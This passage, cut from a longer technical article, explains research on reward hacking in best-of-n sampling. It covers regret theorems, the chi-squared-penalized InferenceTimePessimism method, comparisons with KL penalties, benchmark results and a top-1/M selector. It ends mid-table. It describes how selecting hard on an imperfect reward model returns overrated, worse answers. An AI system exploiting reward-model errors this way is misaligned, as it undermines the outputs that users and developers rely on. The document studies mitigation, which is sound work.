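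Pooling answers to different prompts can also make r misleading. Easy prompts get good answers with high scores, which raises the correlation, but best-of-n can't swap a hard prompt for an easy one. The theorem still holds for pooled data if the gains are also measured in pooled standard deviations. If half of the proxy's variance comes from differences between prompts, selecting among 8 answers to the same prompt raises the proxy by only 1.01 pooled standard deviations instead of 1.42, while chi-squared stays the same. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.71 to 0.24.

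Laidlaw and colleagues use the same effect to prove that the guarantee can be useless. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct a decision problem in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet the guaranteed gain is zero or negative for every policy. In their construction for r up to 1/2, at least half of the proxy's variance comes from a situation where the policy has no real choice. They conclude that it is hard to say in general when the bound can be positive, and use experiments to show that it often is.

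### How far best-of-n falls short of a better policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem compares a policy with the base model. In their best-of-n paper, Huang and colleagues instead bound the regret, which is the shortfall in average true reward against some better comparison policy. They work with one prompt at a time and assume three things:

- The true reward and the proxy both lie between 0 and a maximum R.
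- The proxy's mean squared error under the base model is ε².
- The comparison policy has coverage coefficient C, meaning that its average density ratio is C.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that once n is larger than a constant times C × ln(R/ε), the regret of best-of-n is at most of the order of

R × C × ln(R/ε) / n + √(nε²).

The first term is the loss from missing good answers. If the comparison policy favors answers that the base model rarely writes, a small sample may not contain any of them. This loss shrinks as n grows. The second term is the loss from exploited error, and it grows with n.

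The proof compares best-of-n with an imaginary procedure that tries to imitate the comparison policy using the same n draws:

1. Go through the draws and accept each one with probability w/M, where w is the comparison policy's density ratio and M is a ceiling on it. Ratios above M count as M. The ceiling removes at most C/M of the comparison policy's probability, and the chance of accepting none of the draws is roughly e^(−n/M).
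2. Set M to about n/ln(R/ε). The imitation is then off by a probability of about C × ln(R/ε)/n. Rewards differ by at most R, so this costs at most R times as much. That is the first term.
3. Best-of-n takes the highest proxy reward among the draws, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the imitation's.
4. Convert both proxy rewards into true rewards. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error is at most of the order of √(Cε²) for the imitation. For best-of-n it is at most √(nε²), because no answer becomes more than n times as likely. The second of these is the larger, since n exceeds C.

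Without ties, the coverage coefficient of best-of-n is close to n/2, so the error term can be reduced to about √(nε²/2), which still grows as √n.

The two terms are equal when n is (R × C × ln(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3). At that n, the regret is at most of the order of

(R × C × ε² × ln(R/ε))^(1/3).

Ignoring the logarithm, the bound shrinks like ε^(2/3), so making the reward model's typical error eight times smaller makes the bound only about four times smaller.

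With C = 10, ε = 0.05 and R = 1, the best n is about 71 if we drop constants but keep the logarithm. Each of the two terms is then 0.42, so they add up to 0.84, which is most of the reward's range. At n = 30, the term for missed answers is about 1, the whole range, and at n = 400 the term for exploited error reaches 1. The bound is therefore informative only between these two values of n.

Mean squared error can also overstate the problem, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model that scored every answer 0.05 too low would have ε = 0.05, but best-of-n would return the same answers as it would with a perfect reward model. The standard deviation of the error can therefore replace ε in the argument.

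### What no method can beat

Some of this regret is unavoidable. Proposition 2.3 of Huang and colleagues states that for any method of choosing an answer, there is a problem with mean squared error ε² and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C for which the regret is at least

¼ × √(Cε²).

The result as stated covers C of at least 16, as long as the base model allows policies with that much coverage. Slightly different constants in the proof extend it down to 8.

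The proof uses a reward model that gives every answer a score of 0, and so provides no information. The method nevertheless has to return answers with some distribution, and there are two cases:

- If the method has moved far from the base model, let the true reward be low on the answers it favors. The method then loses to the base model itself.
- If it has stayed close, let the true reward be high on answers favored by some policy farther away. The method then loses to that policy.

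In both cases, an adversary can spread the error in proportion to the difference between the two policies' density ratios, which gives the largest loss for a given mean squared error. The method can't guard against both cases, because the scores are the same in each.

For C = 10 and ε = 0.05, √(Cε²) is 0.16, compared with 0.42 for best-of-n at its best n. Huang and colleagues' sampling method, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves this order, so the gap comes from best-of-n rather than from a lower limit that is too low.

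### When best-of-n is nearly optimal

The gap almost closes if the comparison policy never makes any answer much more likely than the base model does. Let C∞ be its largest density ratio. Theorem 3.4 states that for n of at least C∞, the regret is at most of the order of

R × e^(−n/C∞) + √(nε²).

The improvement comes from the first step of the proof. With the ceiling M set to C∞, the imitation loses none of the comparison policy's probability and fails only if it accepts none of the draws. The chance of failure falls exponentially in n instead of like 1/n. Setting n to C∞ × ln(R/ε) therefore gives a regret at most of the order of √(C∞ε² × ln(R/ε)), which matches the best possible dependence on ε up to a logarithmic factor.

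The table shows what the formulas give for R = 1, again without constants. The second and third columns assume only that the average ratio C is 10. The next two assume that the largest ratio is 10.

| ε | Best n, average ratio 10 | Regret term | Best n, largest ratio 10 | Regret term | √(Cε²) with C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 0.42 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 277 | 0.17 | 46 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
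| 0.001 | 1,680 | 0.041 | 69 | 0.0083 | 0.0032 |

Problems with right and wrong answers belong to the favorable case. If the base model is right with probability s, a natural comparison policy draws only from the base model's right answers. It makes each of them 1/s times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both 1/s. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why best-of-n with a well-chosen n did about as well as their own method on maths and multiple-choice questions. They expect a wider gap under finer measures of quality, such as whether each step of a proof is correct.

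The average and largest density ratios can be very far apart. In one of the paper's constructions, the answers are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. The base model gives answer i probability 3/4^i and the comparison policy gives it 1/2^i, up to a cut-off beyond which the density ratio is constant. With the cut-off at 20, the average ratio is about 7.7, but the largest is about a million. Theorem 3.4 would then require millions of draws, and with that many the error term would be too large to be useful unless ε were tiny.

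### An error that best-of-n is sure to find

Theorem 3.2 shows that best-of-n can incur regret as large as the √(nε²) term. For any sufficiently large n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which the regret is of that order, up to a cap set by the limit on rewards. The coverage coefficient in these problems is small, so a good policy isn't far from the base model.

The construction puts all of the reward model's error on an answer with base probability of about 3/n, which appears among n draws 95% of the time. Because the answer is rare under the base model, the reward model can overrate it by about ε√n while adding only about 3ε² to the mean squared error. The exact construction divides this excess by √8 to keep the mean squared error below ε².

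In the numbered-answer problem with n = 256 and ε = 0.05, answer 4 has a base probability of 3/256, or 1.2%. Its true reward is 0.36, but the reward model gives it 0.64, more than any other answer. Answers 1 to 3 have true rewards slightly above 0.5, and the reward model slightly underrates them. The base model's average true reward is 0.51. Best-of-256 samples answer 4 in 95% of runs and returns it whenever it does, so its average true reward is about 0.37.

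This is hacking even under the stricter definition, because the selected answers are worse than the base model's. Huang and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that best-of-n "provably suffers from reward hacking when N is large". The reward model in the example is quite accurate by the usual measure, with a root mean squared error of 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also give a simpler construction with only three answers, in which best-of-n has a large regret but still improves on the base model. The best answer and a worthless one each have a base probability of about 1/2. The third has probability 1/(2n), and the reward model overrates it by ε√n, ranking it above the best answer. With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, the third answer has a true reward of 0.5, and best-of-100 returns it 39% of the time. The average true reward is about 0.80, which is 0.20 below the best answer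 but above the base model's 0.50. A lower bound on regret therefore doesn't by itself show that best-of-n does worse than the base model.

The second half of Theorem 3.2 shows that for every n, there is a problem with low coverage on which the regret of best-of-n is at least of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. If n is large, the regret comes from the overrated answer. If n is small, it comes from drawing too few of the good answers. In the numbered-answer problem, for example, the comparison policy returns an answer numbered above 8 once in 256 times, while the base model does so only once in 65,536. A hundred draws from the base model contain such an answer at most 0.15% of the time, so if only those answers are good, no way of choosing among the draws can match the comparison policy's 0.39%.

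The theorem shows that for any fixed n, there is a problem on which that n does badly. This rules out a formula that turns C and ε into an n that is safe on every problem. It doesn't show that there is one problem on which every n does badly, and a developer who can measure true reward on the actual task may find a value that works well. Huang and colleagues worry that this is hard to do for each prompt, and the point at which more samples start to hurt may differ between prompts.

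### How the √n rate fits with slower growth

For a Pareto error with tail index a, best-of-n raises the average error in proportion to n^(1/a), which grows more slowly than √n whenever the variance is finite. This is consistent with the lower bound of order √(nε²) in Theorem 3.2, because the theorem uses a different error distribution for each n, while the Pareto result is for a single distribution as n grows.

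Errors that are zero except on one answer in m, where they equal ε√m, illustrate the difference. Their mean squared error is ε² for every m. The table shows the average error of the selected answer, in units of ε, when best-of-n always picks the answer with the largest error. It also includes a Pareto error with index 3, scaled to the same mean squared error, and the Cauchy–Schwarz upper bound.

| Error distribution | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
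|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16ε on one answer in 10 | 2.06 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 10ε on one answer in 100 | 0.96 | 6.34 | 10.0 |
| 31.6ε on one answer in 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.01 | 20.0 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 1.70 | 3.63 | 7.82 |
| Upper limit for any error | 2.29 | 7.09 | 22.4 |

Each of the first three errors grows almost in proportion to n while it is still rare among the draws, and then stops growing. None of them follows √n for long, but the worst of the three at each n does grow at about that rate. It goes from 2.06 to 6.34 to 20.0, a factor of about √10 each time, and is close to the upper limit. The value for the Pareto error, whose distribution is the same at every n, grows by a factor of only about 2.1 each time.

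So a developer with one fixed reward model shouldn't expect the true reward to keep falling like √n. In the example with 256 draws, best-of-n does no worse than 0.36, the true reward of the overrated answer, however large n becomes. The worst-case rate matters when the developer knows ε but not where the errors are, because then any of these distributions could be the real one.

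## How can a method limit chi-squared divergence while sampling?

In best-of-n sampling, a larger n makes it more likely that a good answer is among the draws, but it also selects harder on the proxy reward. Huang and colleagues separate these two effects in a method they call InferenceTimePessimism. A coefficient β sets how strongly the method penalizes chi-squared divergence, and therefore how cautious the policy is, so n only affects how closely the output follows that policy.

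### The target policy

For each prompt, the method aims for the policy that maximizes

average proxy reward − (β/2) × chi-squared.

The paper writes the penalty as β times the divergence because its definition of chi-squared already includes the 1/2.

Let r be an answer's proxy reward and w its density ratio. Raising w slightly adds r to the objective and subtracts β(w − 1), both per unit of the answer's base probability. If this net benefit were larger for one answer than for the others, moving probability to it would improve the policy. So at the optimum r − β(w − 1) has the same value for every answer the policy can return. Solving for w gives

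w = (r − λ)/β if r is above λ, and w = 0 otherwise.

The threshold λ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The method never returns answers that score below λ, and the density ratio rises linearly with the score above it. Under best-of-n, the ratio instead depends only on an answer's rank.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with proxy rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and the base model gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Let β be 0.02. If the threshold lies between 0 and 0.5, only the upper two answers count, and the condition on the probabilities is

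0.09 × (0.5 − λ) + 0.01 × (1 − λ) = 0.02.

This gives λ = 0.35. The density ratios are 0.15/0.02 = 7.5 for the middle answer and 0.65/0.02 = 32.5 for the top one, so their new probabilities are 0.675 and 0.325. The coverage coefficient is 0.675 × 7.5 + 0.325 × 32.5 = 15.6, so chi-squared is 14.6. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns the top answer approaches 1, and its chi-squared approaches 99.

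Now suppose the scores of the lower two answers are correct, but the top answer may be either as good as its score or worthless. The table shows the average true reward in both cases.

| Policy | P(middle) | P(top) | Chi-squared | True reward, top worthless | True reward, top good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
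| β = 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 9.9 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 14.6 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 31.5 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-of-25 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 9.5 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Best-of-n, n very large | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |

With β = 0.02, the user gets 0.34 if the top answer is worthless and 0.66 if it is good. Best-of-n with a very large n gives 0 and 1 in the same two cases. The method hedges because it is impossible to tell from the scores which case holds.

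The value of β can be too large or too small. At β = 0.2, the policy stays so close to the base model that it mostly returns the answer that scores 0, and it does badly in both cases. At β = 0.005 or below, it returns only the top answer and offers no protection.

Best-of-n can also hedge if n is small. In the bad case, its true reward peaks at about n = 25, where it does slightly better than β = 0.02. But β = 0.05 beats best-of-25 in both cases, at nearly the same chi-squared divergence. Best-of-25 returns the zero-scoring answer 7% of the time, while the penalized policy never does.

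### Estimating the threshold from n draws

In practice, nobody knows the base model's probabilities for all possible answers, so the method estimates λ from a sample. It draws n answers, scores them, and looks for the value of λ at which the sample average of w is 1. Huang and colleagues do this by sorting the scores and working upwards:

1. Assume that every answer in the sample counts. The threshold would then be the average score minus β.
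2. If that value is below the lowest score, stop.
3. Otherwise, drop the answers with the lowest score and recompute the threshold from the rest. It is the sum of their scores divided by n, minus β, all divided by the share of the sample that remains.
4. Repeat until the threshold is below every remaining score and at or above every dropped one.

For the three-answer prompt with exact probabilities, step 1 gives 0.055 − 0.02 = 0.035. This is above 0, so the answers that score 0 drop out. The next value is (0.055 − 0.02)/0.10 = 0.35, which is below 0.5, so the search ends. Sorting takes most of the time, so the method needs about n log n operations, which is negligible compared with generating the answers.

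A small sample can give a poor threshold. In 100 draws, the top answer is expected once but has an 8% chance of appearing three or more times. If it appears three times and the middle answer appears the expected nine times, the estimated threshold is 0.46. Sampling fresh answers with that threshold would return the top answer 59% of the time instead of 32.5%. With 1,000 draws, drawing 13 top answers instead of the expected 10 raises that rate only to 35%.

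### Rejection sampling

Once the threshold is set, the method uses rejection sampling, the accept-or-reject procedure from the proof of Theorem 3.1, to produce an answer with the right probability.

Let R be the highest possible score. The largest density ratio the policy can have is M = (R − λ)/β, and the method accepts an answer with probability w/M. For a score above the threshold, β cancels out of this expression:

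acceptance probability = (r − λ)/(R − λ).

In the example, the method always accepts the top answer, accepts the middle one 0.15/0.65 = 23% of the time, and always rejects the third. The user receives the first accepted answer. The top answer is drawn and accepted 1% of the time, and the middle one 9% × 0.23 = 2.1% of the time. The accepted answers therefore have the target proportions of 32.5% top and 67.5% middle.

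On average, one draw in M is accepted, which is one in 32.5 here. The chance that every draw is rejected is 4.4% with 100 draws and 0.2% with 200. If all are rejected, the published algorithm returns one more draw from the base model. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues instead returned the highest-scoring draw, as best-of-n does.

The procedure needs only answers, their scores, and a value for R, so it works with a model that a developer can query but not retrain. Setting R too high doesn't change the target policy, but it lowers every acceptance probability and so requires more draws.

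The density ratios must average 1. Without the cut-off at zero, they would average (average proxy reward − λ)/β, and the cut-off can only raise that average. The threshold λ is therefore at least the base model's average proxy reward minus β, which means M is at most 1 + R/β. Once n is several times 1 + R/β, the threshold and the chance of acceptance are both reliable, and drawing more answers hardly changes what the user receives. In the example, a million draws would still give a chi-squared divergence of 14.6.

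### The same β gives each prompt a different chi-squared

InferenceTimePessimism penalizes chi-squared but doesn't cap it at a chosen number. Averaging w = (r − λ)/β over the new policy gives

1 + chi-squared = (average proxy reward under the new policy − λ)/β.

Together with the lower limit on λ, this means chi-squared is at most the gain in proxy reward divided by β, which is at most R/β. For β = 0.02 and scores between 0 and 1, the limit is 50. Actual values are often much lower and depend on the prompt.

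Suppose the base model already does well, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the answers that score 0, 0.5 and 1. With β still at 0.02, the policy returns only the top answer, but chi-squared is 0.67 because the base model already returned that answer 60% of the time. On a hard prompt, with the same β and probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, chi-squared is 8.0. The threshold is then slightly negative, so the policy excludes no answers and still returns the zero-scoring one 72% of the time.

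The penalized policy's chi-squared also depends on the scale of the scores. If the three scores in the original example were 0, 0.05 and 0.1, best-of-n would behave exactly as before, but the penalized policy would have a chi-squared of 0.74 instead of 14.6, as if β had been ten times larger. A β tuned for one reward model may therefore not suit another, or may not suit prompts on which the same model's scores are close together.

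A fixed cap would require a different β for each prompt. A developer can estimate everything in the formula above from the scored sample, then adjust β until chi-squared reaches the cap. For a cap of 20, the original example needs β = 0.0143, and the version with scores a tenth as large needs 0.00143.

When the threshold is below every score, chi-squared is the variance of the proxy reward divided by β². If a very heavy upper tail gave the proxy infinite variance, the penalized objective would have no maximum for any β. The chi-squared bound has the same limitation when the tail index is 2 or less. Huang and colleagues avoid it by assuming that scores lie between 0 and R.

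### What the method guarantees

Theorem 4.1 limits the regret against a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C, when the proxy's mean squared error under the base model is ε². If n is at least a constant times (R/β) × ln(R/(βε)), the regret is at most of the order of

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β.

The term βC accounts for the regret from too much caution, which keeps the method from moving as far as the comparison policy does, and ε²/β accounts for the regret from too little. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal, so the regret is at most of the order of √(Cε²). No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

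For the exact target policy, before any sampling error, the argument is short:

1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error under any policy with coverage coefficient K is at most √(Kε²). This is the geometric mean of βK and ε²/β, so it is at most their ordinary mean, βK/2 + ε²/(2β).
2. The policy's true reward is therefore at least its proxy reward minus βK/2, minus the constant ε²/(2β).
3. The target policy maximizes the proxy reward minus βK/2, because K is 1 + chi-squared. Its value is thus at least as high as the comparison policy's, which is the comparison policy's proxy reward minus βC/2.
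4. The comparison policy's proxy reward is at least its true reward minus √(Cε²).

Together, these steps show that the regret is at most √(Cε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β). The method has "pessimism" in its name because, as step 2 shows, it maximizes a guaranteed minimum of the true reward instead of the proxy's estimate.

In the three-answer example with a worthless top answer, the error is 1 on an answer with base probability 0.01, so ε² is 0.01. At β = 0.02, the guaranteed minimum is 0.66 − 0.16 − 0.25, or about 0.26, and the true reward is 0.34.

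For C = 10, ε = 0.05 and R = 1, the best β is about 0.016, and the bound for the exact target policy is 0.32. The corresponding sum for best-of-n was 0.84, though that figure left out constants and the two aren't strictly comparable. The theorem's minimum n is about 450 if we drop the constant, compared with 71 for best-of-n at its best setting.

A developer rarely knows C or ε, so choosing β still takes trial and error. Huang and colleagues argue that choosing β is easier than choosing n for best-of-n, because the developer can set n as high as the available compute allows and then tune β.

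### "Scaling-monotonic" means a floor

Huang and colleagues describe the method as scaling-monotonic. They prove that, for a fixed β, the same lower limit on performance holds for every sufficiently large n. Despite the name, they acknowledge in a footnote that true reward may fall as n rises if it starts above that limit.

This happens in the example with a worthless top answer. When the method picks from a batch of n draws in proportion to the estimated weights, with β = 0.02, the average true reward is about 0.353 at n = 40 and 0.348 at n = 100, and it settles at 0.338 as n grows. Small batches do slightly better because many of them don't contain the bad answer. With best-of-n, the average falls from 0.327 at n = 40 to 0.183 at n = 100 and then to zero.

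The floor can also be too low to guarantee anything, because the term ε²/β can exceed R if β is much too small for the size of the reward model's errors.

### How many draws are necessary

With the best β, the guarantee in Theorem 4.1 requires roughly R√C/ε draws, apart from logarithmic factors. Theorem 4.2 shows that the dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. For ε up to 1/4 and any n up to about 1/ε, there is a problem with scores between 0 and 1 and a comparison policy with low coverage. On this problem, every method that uses n draws has regret of at least about 1/n, again apart from logarithmic factors.

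If the reward model's typical error ε is 0.001, for instance, a method that makes only 100 draws can have a regret of around 0.01 on such a problem, ten times ε. Reducing the regret to around 0.001 takes about 1,000 draws. At its best setting, best-of-n makes a number of draws proportional to ε^(−2/3), or about 100 here, but it also guarantees only a regret of about 0.01.

### Why not penalize KL instead?

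Replacing chi-squared with KL in the objective gives a policy whose density ratio is proportional to e^(r/β). Developers can also sample from this policy by rejection, as in earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite. Huang and colleagues object that a KL penalty gives weaker protection and that this approach takes too much computation.

Rejection sampling takes about as many draws as the largest density ratio. At R/β = 20, it takes up to about 485 million draws under the KL penalty, but at most 21 under the chi-squared penalty. The worst case occurs only when high-scoring answers are extremely rare, because an answer's ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its base probability. In the three-answer example, no policy has a ratio above 100.

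The two penalties also spread probability differently. We can compare them on that example by choosing the KL coefficient so that the two policies match on one of the divergences. The first row is the chi-squared-penalized policy with β = 0.02.

| Policy | P(zero-scoring) | P(middle) | P(top) | True reward, top worthless | True reward, top good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 0 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
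| KL penalty, same chi-squared (14.6) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| KL penalty, same KL (2.49 nats) | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

At the same chi-squared, the KL-penalized policy is worse in both cases. At the same KL, it does better if the top answer is good and much worse if it isn't. Exponential weights favor the highest score so strongly that the middle answer gets little probability, even though its score is reliable in this example.

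### The training-time forerunner

The idea of using a chi-squared penalty against reward hacking came from training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, by some of the same researchers, introduced χPO, which modifies direct preference optimization. That common method trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. χPO replaces the logarithm of each answer's density ratio in the standard loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty.

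χPO has a guarantee of the same kind as Theorem 4.1, but a developer has to retrain the model to use it or to change β. InferenceTimePessimism leaves the model unchanged and pays for extra draws on every prompt. Its target can also exclude answers completely, whereas the logarithm in χPO keeps every probability above zero.

### Experiments

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on three sets of questions with checkable answers:

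- the GSM8K test set
- college maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark
- 512 problems from MATH, a set of harder maths problems.

The base models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-Mini and Phi-3-Small. Four reward models scored the answers. From smallest to largest, they were OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and ARMO-RM (about 8 billion).

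For each setting, the team drew subsets 50 times from its pool of about 20,000 answers per prompt. The main comparison, at n = 2^13 (8,192), was between best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism with the best β the team tried. The team used the same draws to estimate the threshold and to run rejection sampling, whereas the published algorithm calls for a fresh set.

The table shows the GSM8K results for the smallest and largest reward models. Each figure is the relative percent change in accuracy from the base model. For example, a 50% increase would take a model from 40% accuracy to 60%.

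| Base model | OASST, chi-squared penalty | OASST, best-of-n | ARMO-RM, chi-squared penalty | ARMO-RM, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.87 | −5.61 | +12.44 | +13.12 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.25 | −3.06 | +4.79 | +5.87 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.20 | −4.35 | +29.66 | +30.49 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.15 | −12.10 | +53.19 | +63.69 |

With OASST, best-of-n made all four models less accurate than answering once, and the penalty prevented this. The lifts with the penalty were small, so OASST still wasn't a useful reward model. With ARMO-RM, best-of-n did better than the penalized method on all four models, although for Phi-3-Mini the gap is within the reported uncertainty of about one point. For Mistral-7B, the penalty reduced the lift by about ten points.

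The pattern is similar across all the published comparisons. For the two smaller reward models, the penalized method had the higher average in 20 of 22 cases, with one tie. For the two larger ones, it did in only 8 of 22. Many of these differences are well within the noise, and the cases share prompts and answers, so they aren't 44 independent tests. But the results suggest that the penalty mainly helps when the reward model is poor.

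The comparison favors the new method in one respect, because the team tuned β but fixed n at one large value for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, write that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in practice, either by performing better or by needing fewer draws. Block also co-wrote the original paper.

The losses with ARMO-RM are a little odd, since InferenceTimePessimism becomes best-of-n as β goes to zero. A wide enough search over β should have come close to the best-of-n result. Presumably the smallest β tested was still too large for a reward model that good.

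Huang and colleagues attribute the many insignificant differences to their use of right-or-wrong tasks, which favor best-of-n. That doesn't fully explain the results at n = 8,192, because the theoretical error term keeps growing with n even on these tasks. For the results with larger reward models, a simpler explanation is that few wrong answers outscored the right ones. Huang and colleagues note that accuracy under plain best-of-n kept rising with n for some combinations, which they expected when a base model's answers resemble the reward model's training data.

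With a tuned β, the method's accuracy rose almost steadily with n. For Mistral-7B, the method showed less reward hacking than best-of-n over a range of β values, but β usually had to be tuned to avoid it completely. When β was small, accuracy dipped slightly at small n, where rejection sampling often accepted no responses and the method fell back on best-of-n.

Only one experiment tested whether the gap between the two methods is wider, as expected, when answer quality varies by degree. It used 128 open-ended questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o-mini compared each selected answer with one from the base model. With only five repetitions per question, the results were too noisy to distinguish the two methods.

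### Later tests

No exact replication seems to have appeared, but two later papers include the method as a baseline. Hsu and colleagues come closest to the original set-up, using the same three benchmarks and four reward models, and three of the same base models, with n up to 1,024. Best-of-n again showed reward hacking at large n. The chi-squared method resisted it, but its gains levelled off early.

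That levelling-off may be partly due to how they define the method. Their formula weights each answer by 1 + r/t, where t is a temperature setting, and has no threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, this gives the same policy as Huang and colleagues' formula with β equal to t plus the base model's average score. So β cannot fall below that average, however small t is. In the three-answer example, the top answer's probability could not exceed 18%. On a prompt where the average score is 0.5, no answer could become more than twice as likely as under the base model. If the experiments used this formula, they tested the original method only at larger values of β, which keep the policy closer to the base model.

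In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested chi-squared sampling on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an OpenAssistant reward model. The accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512, the kind of decline chi-squared sampling is meant to prevent. They describe the method as effective at preventing this decline but overly conservative in practice. Block also worked on the original method, so this isn't an independent test.

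## Do other limits work better than a chi-squared cap?

The case for limiting chi-squared divergence depends on judging a reward model by its mean squared error, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality pairs with chi-squared. Sriraman and Block argue that there is no other reason to prefer chi-squared and that a different measure of error leads to a different limit.

### Counting misordered pairs

Their alternative is the pairwise error, written η here, which measures how much the proxy and the true reward disagree when ranking two answers drawn from the base model. A pair counts 1 if the rankings are opposite, 1/2 if only one of the rewards ties the two answers, and 0 if the rankings agree. η is the average over all such pairs.

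η and the output of best-of-n depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying the scores by ten changes neither. A heavy tail can't make η infinite. Developers train reward models to predict which of two answers people prefer, which is close to what η measures.

A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small squared error, or vice versa. If a reward model doubles every true reward, its pairwise error is zero, but its squared error can be arbitrarily large. Sriraman and Block describe a prompt where half the answers are excellent and the rest are almost equally poor. A tiny amount of noise scrambles the order of the poor answers, so the pairwise error η is at least 1/16 however small the squared error is.

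They measure performance by the win rate against the base model, for which the base model itself gets 1/2. If no answer becomes more than M times as likely, switching from the proxy's ranking to the true one changes a policy's win rate by at most M × η. For policies with some larger ratios, one adds the E_M divergence:

E_M = the base-model average of (w − M), counting only answers with w above M.

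E_M is the total probability that a policy gives to answers in excess of M times their base probability. In the earlier three-answer table, the strange answer had a ratio of 50 and a base probability of 0.001, so E_10 is 0.001 × (50 − 10) = 0.04.

A few very large ratios hardly affect E_M if they carry little probability. In the numbered-answer problem, the comparison policy's largest ratio is about a million, but E_100 is 0.0024. A policy whose ratios never exceed 100 can therefore match all but 0.24% of the comparison policy's probability.

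### Tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate

Theorem 3 of Sriraman and Block bounds how far the win rate of best-of-n falls short of any comparison policy's. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

n × η × ln(1/η) + E_M, with M = n/ln(1/η).

The proof follows the one for expected reward, in which rejection sampling imitates the comparison policy, but it measures losses in win rate. Capping the comparison policy's ratios at M lowers its win rate by at most E_M. Switching from the true ranking to the proxy's lowers the capped policy's win rate by at most M × η, and switching back to the true ranking lowers best-of-n's by at most n × η. With M = n/ln(1/η), the imitation fails with probability about η.

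If we know only the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence, E_M is at most on the order of chi-squared/M. With the best n, the shortfall is then on the order of √(η × chi-squared), ignoring logarithms.

Theorem 4 gives a matching lower bound, assuming that no single answer has a noticeable base probability. For any selection method, there is a problem with pairwise error at most η on which the shortfall is at least on the order of M × η + E_M, even at the best M. The proof picks a set of answers that are rare under the base model and that the method doesn't favor, and makes them the best without the method being able to tell. Tuned best-of-n is therefore optimal in the worst case up to a logarithmic factor, whereas it was not for expected reward.

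These bounds are of little use for reward models with realistic errors. If a reward model misorders 20% of pairs, n × η reaches 1 at n = 5, which is already the largest possible shortfall in a win rate.

The bound is even less useful for right-or-wrong tasks if the reward model gives continuous scores. Two right answers tie in true reward but not in score, so the pair counts 1/2 toward η. If the base model is right half the time, η is at least 0.25, even if the reward model ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The bound is useful on such tasks only if the scores are also binary.

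### Sampling from the top 1/M

Best-of-n can still suffer from reward hacking when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that maximizes

average proxy reward − R × E_M,

where R is the maximum reward. Raising a ratio beyond M costs R per unit of probability and can gain at most R, so it never pays. The best policy therefore raises the ratio to M for the highest-scoring answers until it has used up all the probability. It samples from the base model's top 1/M of answers and never returns the rest. This is the same rule as the quantilizers proposed in 2015.

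In practice, a developer draws n answers and returns one at random from the n/M highest-scoring answers, rounding n/M up. For example, with n = 1,000 and M = 50, the user gets one of the top 20. If n is no larger than M, the rule is the same as best-of-n.

As with the rewind-and-repeat procedure, the density ratio is M on the answers the policy can return and zero elsewhere, so KL is ln M and chi-squared is M − 1.

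If the proxy ranks responses correctly and there are no ties, sampling from the top 1/M has a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M), and best-of-n has a win rate of 1 − 1/(n+1). Sampling from the top 1/50.5 therefore has the same win rate as best-of-100, 99.0%. Its KL is 3.92 instead of 3.62, and its chi-squared is 49.5 instead of 49.25. Its largest density ratio is 50.5 instead of 100, so if a very rare faulty response gets the top score, it returns that response about half as often.

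A cap of M on the density ratio is stricter than a chi-squared cap of M − 1, and it still limits the average error when the tail index is between 1 and 2.

Theorem 5 gives an upper bound of order E_M + M × η + 1/n on the selector's shortfall in win rate. With M fixed, more draws only improve this guarantee. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when this kind of stability isn't needed.

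In theory, the selector has no such advantage for expected reward, because choosing M involves the same trade-off as choosing n in best-of-n.

### A problem that defeats the chi-squared method

Proposition 2 shows that InferenceTimePessimism, the method from the previous section, can do far worse than the top-1/M selector. For any factor c, there is a problem with a small pairwise error where InferenceTimePessimism's shortfall in win rate is at least c times the selector's, even if each method uses its best setting. The table shows one such problem.

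| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
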